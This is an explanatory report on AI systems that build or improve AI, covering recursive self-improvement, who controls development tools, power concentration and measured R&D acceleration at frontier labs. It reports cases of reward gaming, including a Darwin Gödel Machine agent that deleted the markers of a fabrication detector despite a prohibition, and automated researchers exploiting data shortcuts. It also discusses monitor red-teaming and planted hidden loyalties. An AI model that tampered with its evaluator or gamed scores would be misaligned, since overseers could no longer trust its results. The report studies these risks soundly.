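# Control over AI development tools and self-improving AI, and the concentration of power

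## The tools that build AI and the ways to control them

AI development tools are the models, agents, code, computing power and test systems that people use to write, train, modify and evaluate other AI systems. An agent is an AI model that can run programs, search the web and take other actions, so it can work through a long task with little supervision. For most of the field's history, these tools were ordinary software and people did the thinking. But at frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest level of capability, AI models now write most of the code and do a growing share of the research for the next models.

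*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes a disagreement about what this amounts to. Some observers see the start of a feedback loop that could run out of control, while others see nothing stranger than the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Who controls the tools matters on either view, but it matters far more if the loop is real.

### How a frontier model is made

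An AI researcher forms a hypothesis (say, that a different mix of training data will improve a model's mathematics), designs an experiment to test it on a small model, and decides how much computing power the idea deserves. Toner and colleagues class these as research scientist tasks. Research engineers write the code for the experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Models help with both kinds of work, but Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, that people were still better than models at choosing which problems matter.

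The main tools for writing code are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read a company's existing code, write changes and run them. At Anthropic, another copy of the model then checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. OpenAI's research team also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

Developers then prepare the training data. They collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Language models acting as judges now do much of the filtering, and models also write artificial training data and build practice tasks. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated environments for training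 future models, far more than he could have made himself.

In pre-training, the first of two training stages, developers show a neural network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model. "Compute" means that hardware and the processing time on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, estimates that a pre-training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers use their own chips and others rent them. Research also needs compute,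 because most ideas have to be tested before anyone knows whether they work.

In post-training, developers refine the raw model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers, alternating this training with tests until the model meets their specification. The evaluator is the test or scoring program that determines which changes count as improvements. An agent that searches for improvements will keep whatever scores well, so the person who writes the scoring rule steers the search without having to choose individual steps. In an Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

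Before release, developers add a chat window, filters for harmful content, and "scaffolding", the software that lets the model plan and use tools. Most leading companies then sell access over the internet and keep the weights on servers they control. A developer can also release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot take them back afterwards.

A model's abilities can spread even if its weights are not shared. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the first acquires much of the second's ability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used reasoning outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune others, including DeepSeek-V3, reportedly for about $10,000. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it helps developers who are behind catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

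AI companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and some models are never released. Researchers define this internal deployment in two ways, which cover different models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, limit it to systems available only within the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that do sensitive work inside the company but are also sold outside it, such as Codex. They define internal deployment by task instead, and include any model that a developer uses for AI research, training data, evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition suits the question of control better, because selling a model does not reduce its influence on its successors.

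### Self-modification, automated research and the intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might do all of this themselves is old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

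Good's argument depends on the unstated premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this the proportionality thesis, as Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. If each new design is harder to find than the last, and the difficulty grows faster than the designers' skill, progress slows and eventually stops.

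Writers on the subject often conflate four terms. The simplest is self-modification, which means that a system changes its own code, the software around its model, or its weights. These changes do not necessarily improve the system. Yampolskiy gives the example of a computer virus that rewrites its own code to evade detection software but still does exactly what it did before.

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering that AI systems carry out with little human direction. It need not involve self-modification. For example, an agent might spend a night testing ways to train a smaller model without changing itself. Toner and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, so a company that says it has "automated" some of its research may mean only that AI has sped it up.

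Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a notation that shows where the recursion sits. They call whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver", and write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k) [ X(k) ; Φ(k) ]

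Here X(k) is the thing being revised at version k, Φ(k) is the feedback on it, and I(k) is the improver. In ordinary self-improvement, X changes and I stays fixed, so a system can get better at its tasks over many rounds without getting better at making improvements. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the improver also improves.

The "self" in "self-improving AI" misleads people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in a footnote that the word describes only the structure of the process, which feeds back into itself. A model that helps build an entirely new model is enough, and no single program has to rewrite its own files.

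Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the work the AI must do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes cases where people still do almost everything and cases where the gains quickly fizzle. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point. They do not disagree about the facts, but recursive self-improvement has already begun by Ord's definition and had not by Anthropic's as of mid-2026.

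Self-improving AI could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement alone does not guarantee this. In Yampolskiy's illustration, a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% in speed on the first pass and 3% on the second, then stop improving after a few more.

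### Five kinds of control

"Control" of an AI development tool can mean at least five things. A party may own the tool, meaning it has legal title to the weights, code or chips. It may have permission to use the tool. It may be able to change the tool by retraining the weights or rewriting the model's standing instructions. It may be able to see what the tool does, through logs, tests or inspections. Finally, it may be able to stop the tool.

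Different companies can hold different forms of control, as a made-up case shows. A developer called Alder has built a coding agent, which runs on chips that Alder rents from a data-centre company called Cedar. Birch, a start-up, wants the agent to write the training code for its own small model. The table shows who holds what under each choice Alder could make about its agent.

| | Alder sells access | Alder publishes the weights | Alder keeps the agent for itself |
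|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Alder, and through it the shareholders | Alder, though title now gives it little hold | Alder, and through it the shareholders |
| Use | Birch and other customers | Anyone with the hardware | The staff whom Alder chooses |
| Change | The Alder engineers who can reach the weights | Anyone with the hardware | The Alder engineers who can reach the weights |
| See | Alder, any outside testers it admits, and each customer for its own sessions | Each user for its own copy; nobody for all of them | Alder, and any outsiders it admits or the law requires |
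| Stop | Alder or Cedar | Nobody, once copies have spread | Alder or Cedar |

When Alder sells access to the agent, no one has complete control over it. The shareholders own the agent but could not change it themselves. Birch uses it all day without being able to look inside, although it could distil the agent into a model that it owns and can change, if Alder fails to notice. Cedar can switch off the machines but has no say in what the agent is for. Publishing the weights would let anyone with the hardware use and change the agent, but then no one could stop it.

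The right-hand column matters most for the concentration of power, because almost everything in it is inside one company. Kwon and Casper compare the access that customers and staff have. Customers get metered, logged access through a fixed interface to a model with its safeguards on. Staff may get a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request, and may be able to rewrite its instructions. The internal model may also have permission to change experimental code and launch training runs. Customers, journalists and rival firms can observe a product on sale but not a model used only inside the company, and regulators cannot work out for themselves what internal models exist or what they can do.

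Outsiders can sometimes examine an AI company's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. His access depended on Anthropic's agreement and gave him no power to change or stop anything.

### What concentration of power means

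Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can make large decisions without the consent of others. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a problem profile by Rose Hadshar for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. By the profile's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

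Power can become concentrated at three levels. Between states, one country may gain such a large lead in AI development and chips that other governments lose their bargaining power. Between companies, one developer may advance faster than its rivals or deny them the best tools. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make this more likely by widening the capability gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind. Within a company, a few executives or engineers may direct a very large AI workforce while their colleagues lose access to the strongest models or lose their jobs.

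A measure that limits the concentration of power in one way can increase it in another. Tighter security at a developer keeps its methods and weights from spreading, which favours the leading company over its competitors, but it also makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model in secret. 80,000 Hours guesses that the net effect is less concentration. Government oversight may similarly make a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier.

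Who controls AI is a separate question from whether AI will take people's jobs. If open-weight models put half the world's accountants out of work, that would be a social calamity, but control over AI might still be as widely spread as before. A developer could also concentrate control without dismissing anyone, by restricting its best research model to twenty trusted people. Job losses do affect control when staff act as a check on their leaders. Large undertakings have always needed many workers, who could object, leak or leave. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader who can do the same work with AI systems no longer has to persuade those workers.

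The danger that AI escapes human control is also separate, though more closely related. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. When power concentrates among people, the systems may work exactly as intended, and the danger comes from whose intentions they serve. But the two dangers can arise in similar ways. Ord warns that a single AI with its own aims could corrupt every later generation it helps build, and a person with enough access could plant a hidden loyalty that is passed on in the same way. Checking models for hidden aims guards against both dangers.

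Other remedies for unsafe AI could help concentrate power. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, which is an argument for letting one company or government project get ahead, but doing so would concentrate power in that project. Someone planning to seize power with AI also has to worry that the AI will act against them, so making AI systems reliably obey their operators removes one reason to hesitate.

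## How systems that modify or improve themselves work

Any system that changes itself needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The earliest rigorous design, the Gödel machine, requires a mathematical proof that a change is good. Later designs run the changed system on a test and judge it by the score. These designs are practical to build, but they can identify good changes only as well as the test can.

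### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The designer begins by writing down what the machine is for, in the form of a utility function. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

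u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, including its own code, and Env is the state of its environment. The reward at time t is r(t), and the machine stops running at time T. E is the expected value, an average over the ways the environment might respond. The designer also supplies axioms in formal logic that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, the starting code, the utility function and whatever people know about the environment.

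The machine then runs two programs side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre. The other searches through pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and a proof, until it finds a proof of a statement of this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(keep the present program at time t₁)

The machine then switches to the new program, which can replace anything, including the proof searcher. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The proof only has to show which utility is higher, not the exact values. This may be easy if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead.

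If the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for something better. A proof that switching is better therefore also covers waiting for any alternative the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and provided the axioms are consistent. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better by the standard of the old one.

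Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The machine therefore cannot adopt improvements whose benefit is unprovable in its system. It also cannot adopt those whose proofs it fails to find in the time and memory available. Schmidhuber did not think this a serious objection, because people face the same limits. He left open which theorems to build in at the start so that the machine would not have to derive everything from scratch.

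The design has stayed theoretical because most useful changes to an AI system are hard to prove beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. The tool might help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained, and no one has axioms for proving which will happen.

Even a working Gödel machine would optimise only the objective its designer had written down. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, maximises reward. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Every step would be provably correct, but the result would disappoint a designer who had hoped for an ever more intelligent machine.

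### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own source code and then attempts a set of programming tasks, which show whether the edit helped. They assume that an agent that programs better will also improve itself better, because editing its own code is a programming task.

A run starts with an archive that holds a single agent. It consists of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

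1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it passes this stage it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt 200 in all.
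5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive matters because some useful changes look bad at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only its latest or best version could have lost that line of descent.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes that let the agent view a file by line numbers, replace a short passage instead of a whole file, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The changes also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved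 agent solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the edits. It improved at first but soon levelled off. This is evidence that the system benefited from improving the part that makes the improvements, which is what makes self-improvement recursive in Liu and colleagues' notation. But the system could change only some of that part. The model's weights were frozen, and the system could not edit the tests or the rules for choosing parents.

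A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model fees. Newer models have since beaten the experiment's scores, and Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that models had come close to a perfect score on the benchmark. The experiment matters more as a working example of the loop than as a way to get a better coding agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a clear case of a system gaming its test. Zhang and colleagues had set it to stop Claude from writing out the results of tests it had never run, which Claude sometimes did in long sessions. The software added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and a hidden function lowered the agent's score. One agent achieved the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, because its parent had deleted the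 code that added the markers, although the instructions expressly forbade changing them. This disabled the detector but left the underlying problem in place. Another agent reduced the fabrications without gaming the test and scored 1.67.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs other than itself. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write that a person defines the "what" and the system works out the "how". The user describes the problem, supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes the evaluator, which runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores.

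AlphaEvolve keeps a database of every program it has tried. In each round, it picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits. The system applies them, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores it with its score. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones. The user can arrange the tests from easy to hard so that weak candidates drop out early, but testing one candidate can still take around 100 hours of computing time.

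AlphaEvolve can use a model that is often wrong because the evaluator gives bad suggestions low scores and the system doesn't develop them further. However, the system only works on tasks that a program can score, so Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need manual experiments.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and Google then used it across all its machines, according to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026). The announcement also reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the core calculations in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation had taken only about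 a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up had little effect overall.

The Gemini saving is a small example of AI improving the process that makes AI, since Gemini models proposed the edits that made Gemini cheaper to train. But people still reviewed proposals before they were used. For example, when AlphaEvolve suggested removing unnecessary parts of a circuit in Google's AI chips, Google's chip designers checked the change before it went into an upcoming design, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve the Google AI that writes its own code*.

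Writing the evaluator can be the hard part. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An expert can often write a first evaluator quickly, but learns what it left out only after seeing the results.

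### Anthropic's automated researchers

The agents in Anthropic's safety project, published in April 2026, had much more freedom because they designed every experiment themselves. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

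Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

"Student" is the strong model's test score after training with the method under study, and "ceiling" is its score after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap between teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.75.

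The teacher and student were small open-weight models from the Qwen family. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and shared their findings on a forum. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the sandboxes. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score.

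Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. This is a very large gain for the money, although the comparison was unequal. The agents started with the researchers' code for the existing methods, and they worked more than twice the 336 hours that two people have in a week.

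People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and they also gave each agent a different direction to start from. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and ended with a lower score.

The results carried over only in part. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, below the record of 0.97, and they suspect that they did not draw out the model's judgements well enough. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the agents' other ideas. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used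 to find them.

The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On the programming task, they grouped solutions by the AI model that had produced them, then worked out which groups were usually correct. Wen and colleagues had mixed solutions from many models to remove such clues. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same shortcuts.

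Much research can't be checked against known answers, so people must judge the results. The AI Scientist, an automated research pipeline, came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call this an early proof of concept, but also warn that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Peer review is a poor defence against this if reviewers see only the finished paper.

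### Newer systems

*SEIS* (2026) distinguishes two lines of work that have continued in 2026. In one, a fixed agent improves some other program, as in AlphaEvolve and SEIS itself. The SEIS agent rewrites the software that runs trained models, over up to twenty sessions that each last hours and cover the whole codebase. In each session, the agent starts with the code and written reports from earlier sessions.

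In the other line of work, the system changes the agent that makes the improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, so an agent that scores poorly itself can still be worth developing.

Hyperagents, also from 2026, goes further towards recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine follows a fixed procedure for making modifications, but Hyperagents can edit that procedure too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this design with gains in more than one domain.

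### Who directs the loop

The table shows who controls each step. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, so the entries for it show what the design implies.

| System | What changes | Who proposes changes | Who scores them | Who approves them | Who can stop the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its own software | Its proof searcher | The designer, through the utility function | Nobody; a valid proof is enough | Whoever controls the hardware |
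| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around the model; the weights stay frozen | The agent itself | The researchers, through the tests they chose | Nobody; every agent that can still edit code enters the archive | The researchers, or the companies that supply the models |
| AlphaEvolve | Code that the user marks, including code for training Gemini | Gemini models | The user, through the evaluator | Google's engineers, before live use | Google |
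| Automated weak-to-strong researchers | Training methods, and through them a small model's weights | Claude agents, from starting points that people gave them | Anthropic's researchers, through a remote server | Anthropic's researchers, before any wider use | Anthropic |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its procedure for modifying that code | The agent itself | The researchers, through the tests they chose | Nobody, within an experiment | The researchers, or whoever supplies the model |

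AI proposes the changes in every row, but this gives it little control. If Google's engineers rewrote AlphaEvolve's evaluator to reward low energy use instead of speed, the same Gemini models would produce different code without retraining. Whoever pays for the compute sets how long the search runs and how many ideas it can test, and whoever approves the results decides whether they are used outside the experiment.

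*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, including its people, computers and testing procedures. It uses "operational closure" for the share of a potential gain in research ability that reaches the next generation of AI. A system in which many people assess and adopt AI's contributions efficiently can have higher closure than a highly autonomous one whose work keeps failing evaluation. The people who approve changes can therefore weaken the self-improvement loop by rejecting or delaying them, however capable the AI is, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to remove those people.

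The software for running the loop gives its owner much less control, because others can copy it. Zhang and colleagues published their code, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source frameworks that followed AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to outside customers. A small research group could also afford an $18,000 experiment, but the group could not use the result to retrain Gemini or reschedule Google's data centres, because Google controls both.

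Control over the loop can also be divided. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers chose its tests and ran its experiments, but they used models through Anthropic's and OpenAI's paid services, and either company could have ended their access. Google and Anthropic each hold every position in the table, although their owners still rely on staff to write the evaluator. An employee who altered the scoring rule could redirect the search without changing the model, and an executive might not notice.

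### When the owner does not get what was intended

Reward gaming seems to count against the idea that these people direct the process. In the experiment on fabricated test results, Zhang and colleagues wrote the scoring rule, hid the detector, forbade changes to the markers and could have stopped the run at any time. The agent still achieved a perfect score without solving the problem.

They directed the search towards what they had measured instead of what they wanted. No rival took control from them, and the experiment gives no sign that the agent had another goal. The same was true of the automated researchers' shortcuts. The results of such a search are only as good as the owner's ability to express the goal as a score. The Gödel machine that deletes its own proof searcher shows that the gap between the score and the goal would remain even if every change came with a proof.

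An owner can narrow the gap by inspecting the system's work as well as its score. Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score to a few deleted lines because they had kept a record of every modification. But they warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's logic too complex for people to understand. Google DeepMind listed readable code as an advantage of its data-centre scheduling rule, because engineers could interpret the code, predict its behaviour and fix it.

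The problem is more serious when a system can tamper with its evaluator. The agent that deleted the markers disabled part of its evaluator. If that became routine, the "who scores them" column would no longer list a person. Anthropic's remote server kept its agents from reading the answers, though not from exploiting patterns in the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. But they also propose, as future research, letting the agent edit the selection process and the test tasks evolve alongside the agent. Either change would give the system some of the control that people now have.

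Reward gaming offers some protection against a person who wants to use self-improving AI to gain power, because the AI might not do what that person asked. The protection is uneven, because these systems work best on goals that a program can score. A program can easily check whether an agent has cut costs or broken into a computer, but checking whether the agent has respected other people's rights is much harder.

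## How much of AI development AI does now

The systems in the previous section were mostly experiments, each with a goal that a program could score. In the daily work of building frontier models, AI now writes most of the code and leads some of the research, while people still choose most of the directions. AI companies publish figures for how much code AI writes, how much work it leads and how well it does on tests, but these figures don't measure how much faster the models are improving. In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure this at Anthropic and estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

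### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures give equal weight to code for training runs and code for minor internal tools.

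A newer measure, from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers research as well as code. By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, so the 26% is Claude's estimate of its own contribution. More than 90% of the work reached the level "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of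 it was fully autonomous.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same speed test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests verifies. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Models have become very good at meeting a fixed goal, but Anthropic cannot train Claude 52 times faster as a result. Gains are much smaller on code that experts have already tuned. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up one of Gemini's core calculations by only 23%.

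How well AI chooses the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments from research sessions held from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that sent the session off course for a while. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

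Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, which left out the many occasions when researchers chose well. The result therefore does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The human choice is only a fixed baseline for comparing models. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence of progress, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

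### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

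By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June, they were still logging less time than people. The median researcher who used coding agents was consuming over $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth over $7,000. An agent-workday measures only how long agents ran, so hours spent on failed work count the same as productive ones.

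OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by stage of research. Writing code grew the most, followed by technical help and review, and then by launching and monitoring training runs, according to 龙's article *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Decisions about what to work on, or whether to continue or stop, made up a very small part of the agents' work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

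The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the company does not credit agents with the whole increase. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

Google's figures for AlphaEvolve, given in the previous section, measure savings in computing resources and training time that have already been achieved. They are better evidence of a real effect than counts of code or agent hours. But they cover a single system in 2025, so they can't be used to work out AI's share of Google's research.

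### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

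The published case relies mainly on the AECI, which combines scores on many benchmarks and is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
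| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one, at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people who can see only public models would underestimate the pace.

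METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

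The 80% figure is harder to check than the acceleration. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its own index to April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A doubling could therefore come from a new training method that people devised. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR has reasons for crediting AI, but that Anthropic redacted them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

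Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

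A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic to explain. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that withholding these made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could use details of what speeds up research. But the refusal also means the company decides how much legislators may know about how fast its research is progressing.

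### Why code counts and staff surveys overstate the speed-up

Anthropic called the eightfold increase in its code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure the quantity of code, not its quality.

When code takes little effort to produce, people ask for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate what AI added.

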